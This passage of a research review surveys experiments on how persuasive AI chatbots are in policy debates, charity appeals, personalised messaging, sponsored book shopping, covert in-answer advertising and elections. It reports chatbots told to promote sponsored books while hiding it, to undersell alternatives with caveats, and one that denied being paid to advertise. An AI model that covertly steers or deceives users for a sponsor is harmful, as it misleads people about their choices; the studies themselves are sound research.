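No individual reliably beat the AI, although the researchers gave the humans a fair amount of help. The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four rounds, and only about the top tenth went on to face the AI. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the proposals that everyone would argue about and spent eight paid hours researching them. The best performers won cash prizes of up to £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour.

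Forty-three debaters then came back for coaching. They spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which is within the range of chance. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 points, down from 6.0 before the coaching. (The 4.6 in the table is lower because it pools the AI's results from all three experiments.)

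### The test of length and speed

The AI had an advantage in length and speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To see how much this mattered, the researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to human length and speed. Its messages averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, nearly 12 points lower. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoying the conversation fell only about half as much. So the unrestricted AI won mainly because it presented more material, and any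 skill at empathy or rhetoric seems to have mattered less.

This is a stronger test than the comparison of prompts, because the researchers directly restricted what the AI could write. But they limited length, speed and the number of claims together, so the test can't show which of these affected persuasion. Other analyses suggest it was the number of claims, which predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they found no reliable difference between AI and human persuaders.

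The restricted AI and the coached debaters weren't perfectly matched either. The AI averaged 6.4 exchanges per conversation and the debaters 4.7, so it still wrote more, about 350 words to their 280. With equal amounts of text, the debaters might have been slightly more persuasive.

The participants were poor at noticing false claims. When their partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims, they were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up. Their sense of having learned something was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Users' objections to being misled therefore offer little protection if they can't tell when it happens.

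### From opinions to donations

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment involved money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. A control group had a conversation about an unrelated subject. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

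The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. Its advantage can therefore extend to behaviour, at least for a small sum that the participant had only just received. The result doesn't show that the AI would beat a canvasser on a doorstep, because these canvassers had to type instead of speaking face to face. They also couldn't paste in prepared answers, which may have slowed them further.

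The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, four and a half months after the first. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A sponsor would benefit much more from a conversation shortly before a purchase or a vote than from one half a year earlier, unless repetition maintains the effect, which these experiments didn't test.

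A 10-point average shift in opinion may come from large changes in some people and almost none in the rest. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), participants reported their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half of them barely changed their opinion. The others shifted a good deal early on, then drifted part of the way back. The analysis covered only 84 people, so these proportions are rough.

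### How much personal data adds

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. In the other two, they trained the model or the reward model on conversations accompanied by such explanations and by details like age, education and party. The average gain in persuasion was 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Anyone who shares Rogoff's view of personal data would expect a larger effect.

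Other researchers have reported larger effects. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) examined messages tailored to people's personality and moral values. The researchers had OpenAI's models write, for example, one iPhone ad for an outgoing person and another for a quiet one, then checked whether people preferred the ad that suited them. Of the 33 effects they tested, 20 were statistically significant.

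Most of those tests compared ads aimed at different kinds of people. If an outgoing person prefers the outgoing ad to the quiet one, the matching ad may have appealed to her more, or the mismatched ad may have appealed to her less. A sponsor needs to know whether a tailored ad beats an ordinary one, and only the last study tested that. Its 297 participants rated tailored and generic ads for two products. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. For sneakers there was no reliable difference. Nobody bought either product, and what people say they would pay only loosely predicts what they will pay.

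Other experiments suggest that messages tailored to false facts about the reader persuade less than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 200-word political messages tailored to as many as nine facts about the reader, such as age and party. These messages moved opinions by 4.8 points, compared with 6.2 for a generic message and 3.1 for one tailored to false facts. Only the difference between the generic message and the wrongly tailored one was statistically reliable. Using more facts about the reader didn't reliably help. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Wrongly tailored appeals did worst in both, while correctly tailored ones beat generic ones in only one.

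The kind of data used to tailor a message may also matter. Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the iPhone ads, objected that people often don't care much about their own demographic categories, so matching a message to those categories should do little. They expected personality and moral values to work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their experiment had not settled the question, because it tested only one model and one way of writing the prompt. They had earlier described a 2023 evaluation by Ben Tappin and colleagues, the most extensive at the time, as finding that targeting by demographic and political traits gave a real advantage, though only on some issues.

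Some evidence supports tailoring messages to personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon and colleagues, 2024) estimated how well real political ads from Facebook suited people who are open to new experiences. Participants found ads more persuasive when the ads more closely matched their own openness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that a pop-up warning did not remove the benefit of such targeting. But the 2024 study measured how persuasive the ads seemed, which is an imperfect guide to how far they change minds. This difference may explain part of the conflict over personalisation, because the studies with the weakest results measured changes of opinion.

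### When a few facts about a person helped

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for personalisation in conversation. In the study, 900 participants held short online debates with a person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent had information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

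With this information, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent without it. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81 percent higher. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that 81 percent more people changed their minds. When GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 percent of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human. Having the information did not make humans more persuasive.

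This seems to contradict the half-point effect in the larger study. Chance may explain some of the difference. The 81 percent estimate has a plausible range of 26 to 161 percent, and the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the information only just reached statistical significance.

GPT-4's instructions also limited it to one or two sentences at each of the debate's three stages. Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference in style between its personalised and ordinary arguments, and they suspect that the personal information affected which issues it brought up. This is plausible because a chatbot that can give only one reason for the tram would benefit from knowing whether the voter has children at school or a shop on the route, while one that can write 300 words at a time can mention both and let the voter respond to whichever matters. Nobody has tested this directly, but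 it would explain why personal data helped GPT-4 in a short debate and added so little in the longer conversations.

Personalisation can even make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people an imaginary decision about a city's flood defences, then had GPT-5.4 argue against the experts' advice. For some participants, it explained the same arguments with comparisons from their own job or hobby. When the assistant's tone was neutral, these comparisons made it less persuasive by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. One possible reason is that they made the answers longer without adding anything about floods. The loss mostly disappeared when the assistant was also warm and friendly, but the personalised version never did better than the plain one.

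Yazan and colleagues also point out that some earlier experiments gave every chatbot personal information, so they couldn't show what the information contributed. They cite research on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues, in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy across three experiments. When a fourth experiment included a group without personalised answers, the difference was no longer significant.

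A chatbot without a file of personal facts can still learn about a person from the conversation. If a voter types that he is worried about the noise, the chatbot can answer that worry in its next message. These experiments measure how much a file adds to what the person reveals while talking, and it may add little simply because people reveal so much.

### Chatbots that remember

A chatbot that keeps notes from one conversation to the next could gather more information about a user than any of these studies provided. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 992 people who asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third group's had only the current conversation.

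People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over the days and became more willing to take its advice. Memory and profiles had no detectable effect on closeness. After the first conversation, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than the control group, even in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember yet. That chatbot already had instructions on how to personalise its replies, which the researchers think may explain the difference. The gap had narrowed considerably by the end.

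The clearest sign that memory could benefit a sponsor was that the number of personal details participants revealed grew faster in the memory group than in the control group. The difference in the average number just missed statistical significance, and participants did not report opening up more. Still, the result suggests that memory could help a chatbot draw out information, which is the first stage of Rogoff's scenario, even if it does little for persuasion. The chatbots weren't promoting anything, so the study doesn't show what a sponsor could do with personal details gathered over five days.

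### What a sponsor can buy

The models that beat the debaters were commercial products given a prompt, with no extra training in persuasion and no information about the people they talked to. A local campaign or a small shop could therefore get most of the benefit from an ordinary subscription and a short prompt, if the model's maker allows it. Its competitors could do the same. If both sides in the tram referendum use the same model, neither gains much over the other, and the chatbot mostly replaces less effective or more expensive ways of making the case. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply the models could then hold the real power, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

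The format will also affect how much of the benefit a sponsor gets. Someone reading on a laptop can take in 300 words at a time. Text messages and phone calls allow much less, so the AI would probably lose most of its lead over a skilled human in those formats. It might still be worth buying, since the restricted AI was as persuasive as a coached champion and doesn't have to be paid by the hour.

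Special training in persuasion is harder to get and currently adds little to the best models. It makes more sense for a sponsor who wants to run a small open-source model privately, for instance because commercial providers forbid the intended use. The training requires tens of thousands of conversations, each with a record of how much it changed the person's mind, and these are hard to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in both of the large studies, doesn't allow its researchers to share such transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. A company that runs a popular chatbot and can see what its users buy afterwards could collect similar data much more easily.

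Personal data may be more useful for choosing whom to talk to than for choosing what to say. In the 2025 experiments, people who disagreed at the start moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for everyone. That 5.8-point difference is many times larger than the 0.43 points from personalising the conversation. Part of the difference exists only because people who already agree have less room to move, and an opponent who moves 15 points may still be an opponent. Even so, a campaign with a list of voters would probably do better by using it to choose whom to talk to, and then giving them all the same well-informed chatbot.

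## How chatbots steer purchases

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* provides the best evidence that chatbots can change what people buy. It reports two experiments that Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University ran in January and February 2026. When they told a chatbot to promote certain books, 61 percent of participants chose one of those books, compared with 27 percent when the chatbot only listed them first. That is a very large effect, but the books were cheap and the participants weren't spending their own money. There is much less evidence from real shops.

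### One shopper's session

The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. They paid each participant $2 for about 11 minutes of work and promised them a book of their choice from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles priced between $3 and $10.

A participant might ask the chatbot for a thriller set somewhere cold. The chatbot searches the catalogue and shows her the five closest matches in a row that she can swipe through. The software picks one of the five at random to count as sponsored, although no publisher has paid. She can ask for something shorter or funnier and get five more books, again with one sponsored, or she can click on a book, which ends the session.

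A survey then asks whether she noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books the chatbot seemed to favour. Next she can keep her book or swap it for $1. Finally the researchers tell her what the experiment was about, reveal which books were sponsored, and let her choose between the book and the dollar again. (They later found that they couldn't deliver the e-books and paid out the price instead, but during the experiment everybody expected a real book.)

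One version of the session used an ordinary search page, and the other four used a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

| Version | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Kept the book, before and after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Top of each results page | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1%, 31.8% |
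| Neutral chat | First in the row, with the catalogue's description | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3%, 27.0% |
| Persuasive chat | First in the row, with an undisclosed instruction to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6%, 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | Promotion with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.8%, 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | Promotion subtle enough to escape notice | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2%, 33.0% |

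### What the instruction added

One book in five was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one 20 percent of the time. People using the search page did so only slightly more often. Putting a random book at the top of a list had almost no effect by itself.

Moving from the search page to the neutral chat added 4.4 percentage points, with a plausible range of about −4 to 13, so the conversational format may have had a modest effect or none. In the persuasive chat, the sponsored books kept the same positions as in the neutral chat, but the model was instructed to promote them and wrote descriptions meant to sell them. This added 34.4 points, with a plausible range of 25 to 43. A sponsor therefore gains much more from having a chatbot promote its books than from only appearing in the chatbot's list.

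Hiding the persuasion made it weaker. The model in the ordinary persuasive version also didn't disclose the sponsorship, but there was no limit on how pushy it could be. When the researchers told it to avoid arousing suspicion, its gain over the neutral chat fell by about 60 percent, to 14 points, which would still be a good result for an advertiser.

All five models promoted the sponsored books effectively. In the persuasive version, the share of participants choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48 percent with GPT-5.2 to 68 percent with Claude Opus 4.5. There were no reliable differences between models, but only about 80 people used each model in each version, so the study could have missed a fairly large one. The system prompt also included a statement that participants had consented to being deceived. A real sponsor couldn't truthfully include it, and some models might promote products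 less readily without it.

In the paper's most striking comparison, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was almost three times as high with the persuasive chat as with the search page. This exaggerates the chat's advantage over existing advertising, because the search page had no sales pitch and real advertisers write their own copy. No version of the experiment put the model's enthusiastic descriptions on an ordinary web page, so the results don't show how much of the effect required a conversation. An online shop might get some of the same effect by rewriting its product pages.

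### Why the label did so little

Labelling the sponsored books and warning participants in advance reduced the share who chose one by 5.7 points. The researchers had predicted a reduction, but this one was not statistically significant. The plausible range runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the experiment doesn't prove that labels are useless. Participants still chose sponsored books far more often than in the neutral chat, which shows that this label left most of the effect in place. The comparison is a little weaker than the others because the researchers tested the labelled version in February and the unlabelled one in January.

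The researchers suspect that participants noticed the label but did not let it change how they judged the chatbot's advice. One reason may be that the label marks only one of the five books. A shopper who sees it may discount the praise for that book but still believe the chatbot's warnings about the other four, even though those warnings are part of the same sales effort.

"Detection accuracy" in the table is the share of the books a participant marked that were sponsored, so someone who reported bias and marked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50 percent. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. In the persuasive chat, 22 percent of participants reported bias, and the books they marked were sponsored 80 percent of the time, which gives the overall figure of about 18 percent. That figure is low mainly because most people never became suspicious. With concealed persuasion, only 15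 percent reported bias, which is not reliably more than the 11 percent who reported it in the neutral chat.

The measure probably understates what people who used the labelled version knew. All of them had read a warning, yet only 40 percent said they had noticed bias. Some of the others may have seen the labels but not thought of a sponsored recommendation as biased.

### How the models steered

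The models used the superlatives, caveats and flat summaries described earlier, and often tied the sponsored books to tastes the participant had mentioned. In the vacuum cleaner example, a chatbot using these methods would call the $300 model "perfect for a home with two dogs" and the $180 model "a basic upright vacuum" that "may struggle with thicker carpets".

Underselling the alternatives seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored book. The researchers compared conversations that differed in how unequally the model treated the books, and found three practices associated with more choices of sponsored books. Caveats about the alternatives had the strongest association, with a difference of about 21 percentage points between equal and completely unequal treatment. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the alternatives and 12 for personal appeals for the sponsored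 book. Superlatives had no clear association, possibly because almost every sponsored description used them, leaving few without them for comparison.

These figures are correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the instruction to persuade but the model selected its techniques in response to each participant. Someone with vague tastes might give the model more opportunity to criticise the other books and also be easier to persuade, in which case caveats would be associated with success without causing it. The coding is also imperfect. Three language models classified the descriptions, and a check on a sample showed that human coders disagreed most often about which descriptions were flat, one of the two techniques with the strongest associations.

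If underselling does work this well, it gives a sponsor who controls a chatbot an advantage over ordinary advertisers. The maker of the $300 vacuum can praise its own product on a search page, but it can't rewrite its competitors' descriptions. A chatbot describes all the options, so its sponsor can make the competing products look dull.

The style also differs from what worked in political conversations, where the most persuasive chatbots made many checkable claims. Here, the chatbots described sponsored books in more confident but slightly less analytical language than other books. Perhaps there is less evidence to cite for a novel than for a tax proposal. A chatbot selling vacuum cleaners might rely more on facts, such as warranties and noise levels.

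### Whether the steering harmed the buyers

Participants who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others did. The rates ranged from 30 to 39 percent across versions, a difference within the range of chance. Participants were also about equally confident that their book suited them, and about equally likely to say they would read it soon, whichever version they used. Users of either kind of chatbot, persuasive or not, rated the overall experience higher than those who used the search page.

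The researchers conclude that the chatbots really convinced participants, because people pushed into a book they didn't want would have taken the dollar more often. This is fair evidence that the experiment didn't seriously harm them, but its design made such harm unlikely. A sponsored book was one of the five closest matches to the participant's request, and the software picked it at random, so on average it was as good and as cheap as the other four. A real sponsor may pay for promotion because buyers would choose another product in a fair comparison. In the flight scenario that Wu and colleagues tested, the sponsored ticket cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

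Another limitation is that the choice between the book and the dollar measures only whether a participant values the book she has at more than $1, a few minutes after a chatbot has praised it to her. She might have liked another book more, but she never finds out what she would have picked without the pitch.

After people learned about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasive versions, 3 in the neutral chat and 1 on the search page. Most people stuck with their choice, as the paper stresses, but only about 150 of the 404 people in the persuasive chat had initially kept their book. Twenty-six of them, roughly one in six, then gave it up, while five others switched from the dollar to the book.

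Some of those 26 may have been reacting to the hidden sponsorship and not to the sales pitch, since the neutral chat also lost people and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. That explanation is harder to apply to the labelled group, whose members had seen the labels all along. The reveal still put off as many of them as in the unlabelled groups, so they apparently learned something from it that they hadn't learned from the labels.

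### What would change in a real shop

About two-thirds of the participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue in which the average book cost $7.40. Most of them evidently didn't care much which book they got, and a choice that matters little is easier to influence. Someone spending $300 on a vacuum cleaner has more reason to resist a pitch or put off the decision.

A real shopper can also read reviews, compare prices or close the window. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up online or consult another AI tool, which was sensible for the experiment but removed an obvious defence. Participants also had to choose something.

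The gap between choosing and buying matters to a sponsor. If people who chose sponsored books kept them as often as everyone else, about 23 in every 100 participants in the persuasive chat ended up with one, compared with 8 in the neutral chat. That is still almost three times as many, but both figures are much lower than the share who chose a sponsored book in each chat, and participants didn't have to pay for the book.

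Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller than it would be in real advertising. A real advertiser would pay to reach people likely to want its product instead of promoting books at random. People may also trust a chatbot they have used for a year more than an unfamiliar shopping assistant they have used for 11 minutes. But a few disappointing purchases could destroy that trust, and a single session can't show which effect would be larger.

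### Ads in answers about other things

The Princeton participants knew they were shopping, whereas Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied people who were not. In *GenAI Advertising*, the first version of *Ads that Talk Back*, they told 179 participants that the task was to assess a chatbot's personality, and had them use it to write stories, plan meals or draft cover letters. Some participants got ordinary replies. Others got replies with about eight product mentions per conversation worked into the text, and for half of these people a small "Sponsored" link appeared in the corner of the reply.

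Most people in the advertising groups noticed brand names, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link never noticed it. With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one without ads, partly because they mistook product links for references. Some ads were more obvious, such as a sentence the chatbot added to one teacher's cover letter about how she used the design tool Canva in her classroom.

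Participants' attitudes changed once the survey brought up advertising. They called the practice manipulative and intrusive, and some felt tricked. Among those who had become suspicious earlier, about 18 had asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop, while only four had clicked the label. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, argue from this study that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. The study supports their claim that the ads are hard to notice. Its evidence that the ads work is much weaker, because it measured opinions rather than purchases and only seven people clicked on any link. Each version of the chatbot had about 30 users, and a discussant named Holtz points out, in slides on the website of the FTC, the American consumer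 protection agency, that such a small sample makes the study's null results less convincing. Holtz adds that choices in the design of the ad system limit how far the findings apply elsewhere.

Taken with the Princeton results, the study suggests that people may not notice a small label, and that a prominent one may make little difference to their choice even when they see it.

Companies also have a reason to keep ads inconspicuous. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people compare versions of the same answer with the same ad in different places. People tended to like an answer less when its ad was easier to notice. When the ad was labelled, their preference shifted towards placing the ad at the end of the answer, which is roughly where OpenAI puts its ads.

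Many people say they dislike ads in chatbot answers, but few would pay to avoid them. In an April 2025 survey of 48 people, reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 65 percent called such ads unacceptable and 4 percent called them acceptable. In a poll reported by Fortune (2026), nearly half of consumers thought commercials would undermine a chatbot's credibility, but only 8 percent would pay a monthly fee to avoid them. Disliking ads also protects people only from the ones they recognise.

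### Evidence from real purchases

A laboratory experiment described by ProMarket comes closer to ordinary shopping. Its 265 participants had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon. Those who relied on conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products. This is a more concrete sign of harm than anything in the book experiment, but the study tested AI shopping advice in general, not a chatbot working for a paying sponsor. The extra spending also can't have been large, since the budget was €15.

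Retailers can run much bigger tests. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised field experiments at an online retailer, including one on a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought. That experiment ran for two months in 2023 with 44,000 customers. A test like this can show whether answering questions well helps a shop sell, which is different from steering customers from one product to another.

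Sellers of sales chatbots have their own evidence, but it deserves less weight. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites a company-affiliated field trial in which a chatbot trained on sales conversations turned a larger share of the visitors who engaged with it into customers than a general-purpose model did. The trial doesn't establish why. Tannenbaum also examined 56 older conversations in which people had told a GPT model that they wanted to buy something. None of the model's first replies contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". That fits the Princeton finding that a chatbot does little selling until told to, although a search for set phrases would miss subtler selling.

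In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) tracked what people did after a chatbot recommended a brand. They work for Scrunch AI, a company that analyses how AI affects shopping, and they linked volunteers' browsing records to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They compared the week after a recommendation with similar periods two to four weeks earlier, counting only people who had shown no recent interest in the brand.

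| Behaviour within a week | Usual rate | After a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% |

When a chatbot mentioned a brand without recommending it, the increases were less than half as large. Searches and website visits for similar brands that the answer hadn't named barely rose, so a general interest in a product such as running watches can't explain the whole pattern. But the recommendations weren't randomly assigned. A person who already had a particular watch in mind may have phrased the question in a way that led the chatbot to name it. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule this out, and they didn't publish the size of their panel.

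Retailers' pages got one extra visit for every 100 recommendations, and the study couldn't measure how many of those visits ended in a purchase. The persuasive chatbot in the book experiment gained 34 choices per 100 people. The two results aren't directly comparable, because people in the book experiment had to pick a book on the spot, while those in the other study were free to do nothing all week. Advertisers have to persuade people who have that freedom. Few people follow up even a direct recommendation, and those who do may arrive through a search engine, so the brand can't easily tell that a chatbot sent them.

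Purchases made through a chatbot's own links are easier to trace. ChatGPT began linking to relevant shops in August 2024, without payment from advertisers. Kaiser and Schulze studied the resulting traffic and sales in *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*. According to Iannelli and Ai, the study found that this channel was growing but still small.

None of these studies tests whether paid steering inside a chatbot's answers changes what people buy with their own money. A large shop could find out by giving some customers a neutral assistant and others one that favours a sponsor, then counting orders. It should also count returns, because a returned product is better evidence of harm than a survey answer given minutes after the sale.

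## How chatbots shift votes and political action

In experiments, a conversation with a chatbot moves political opinions more than a campaign advertisement does, by a margin that depends largely on what people are deciding. Opinions on a little-known ballot measure can shift by ten points or more on a 100-point scale, while preferences between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris shifted by about two to four points. Chatbots are also fairly good at getting people to act on opinions they already hold.

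### Three national elections

The main test of whether chatbots can shift voters' preferences between candidates is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues published in Nature in December 2025. Two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people rated their preference between Harris and Trump from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random, and rated their preference again. The chatbot knew each person's starting preference and had instructions to be respectful and rely on facts. Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

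The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. Czarnek puts it at 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, but Waldron (2026) puts it at 1.51 in the Cornell University release *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. People who already agreed with their chatbot moved only slightly, and conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about personality.

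The team then repeated the experiment in Canada with 1,530 people in the last week before the April 2025 election, and in Poland with 2,118 people in the last two weeks before the May presidential vote. In both countries the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The largest shift came from a smaller test in Massachusetts, where 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

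When the researchers barred the chatbots from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. This fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, although a model that has to avoid facts may just argue badly. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the other side, even though both had instructions to stick to the facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) suggests that the difference reflects imbalances in what the models know.

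### Against real campaign advertisements

Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020, but that comparison uses different groups of people questioned in different surveys. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

Researchers recruited 12,988 Americans in August 2025 for a survey experiment on two policies. In the immigration half, some participants watched a 30–60 second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the same policy with a chatbot, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The human advocate raised the share supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

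The other half concerned a $15 minimum wage, which the chatbots opposed. A technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page, so the researchers took the ad's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. They estimated an effect of 5.9 points for the ad, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The gap is similar to the one on immigration, but the evidence for it is weaker.

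People also gave the chatbots much more attention than the videos. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words, far more than anyone can say in a 30–60 second video, so their advantage per minute may be small or nonexistent. In the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots typically wrote 281 words and showed no advantage over campaign videos, even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer models may have been more persuasive partly because they wrote more.

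A second experiment in November 2025 compared four models, each arguing against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These averages are imprecise because the effect varied a lot between issues and sides. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise and put the models in the same order, with Claude 6 points ahead of Grok. The models are now about a year old, so the ranking may well have changed.

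To find out what the persuasive chatbots did differently, the researchers had one language model propose explanations from samples of the conversations. They reduced these to ten strategies and had another model score 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each. Suggesting a concrete action, such as phoning a state representative, was most strongly associated with persuasion. Each extra point on that score was associated with 0.38 points more movement on the five-point opinion scale. Each extra point for rebutting the participant was associated with 0.33 points less movement, and citing sources and numbers made no difference.

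As in the book experiment, the researchers did not assign these techniques at random, so a chatbot may simply be more likely to suggest phoning a representative to someone who has started to agree. Vargiu and Nai report that Lin and colleagues found that explicit calls to vote were less persuasive than facts.

The results on prompts are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. An instruction to use information raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. The same instruction had worked best in the large British experiments. A sponsor who reuses a successful prompt on another model could therefore make that model less persuasive.

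### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Watching an ad moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which would be a little over 1 point on a scale of 100. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. Attack ads did about as well as positive ones, and Democrats responded about as much as Republicans. (The paper's later *Errata* correct eight mistakes, none of which changes a conclusion.)

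Those people watched the ads in a survey. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 49 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in real campaigns. Their best guess from the existing studies was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800.

In nine of the experiments, which were original to the paper, canvassers from a national organisation asked people at the door which issue mattered most to them, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. This is close to what a political chatbot does, and the average effect on vote choice was zero. The canvassers probably presented far fewer facts than a chatbot would, but the result shows that a personal conversation about the voter's concerns isn't enough by itself to change votes.

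| Method | Decision | When measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad | Presidential vote, 2016 | Right after, in a survey | 0.7 percentage points |
| Mail, calls, canvassing and ads | General elections | Around election day | About 0.1 percentage points |
| Mail, calls and canvassing | Ballot measures | Around election day | 3.2 percentage points |
| Campaign video | College fees for immigrants | Right after, in a survey | 13.5 percentage points |
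| Chatbot | College fees for immigrants | Right after, in a survey | 20.3 percentage points |
| Chatbot | Harris or Trump | Right after, in a survey | 1.5 to 3.9 points on a preference scale, among opponents |

Online ads do no better in field experiments. *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) examines Facebook and Instagram ads that a Democratic-leaning group showed in randomly chosen parts of Florida in 2018. People saw the ads more than 1.1 million times, but the effect on the Democratic vote share was very small.

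### Why well-known candidates are harder to move people on

A short video moved support for the college policy by 13.5 points and presidential vote choice by 0.7, with researchers measuring both effects immediately after viewing. The studies used different samples in different years, but the large gap suggests that the subject matters more than the medium.

Kalla and Broockman offer two explanations. The first is that most people vote by party label in a general election, and American voters increasingly agree with their party on the issues anyway, so facts about a candidate rarely give them a reason to switch. The second is that by election day, voters have had months of news coverage and have absorbed most of the information they care to keep.

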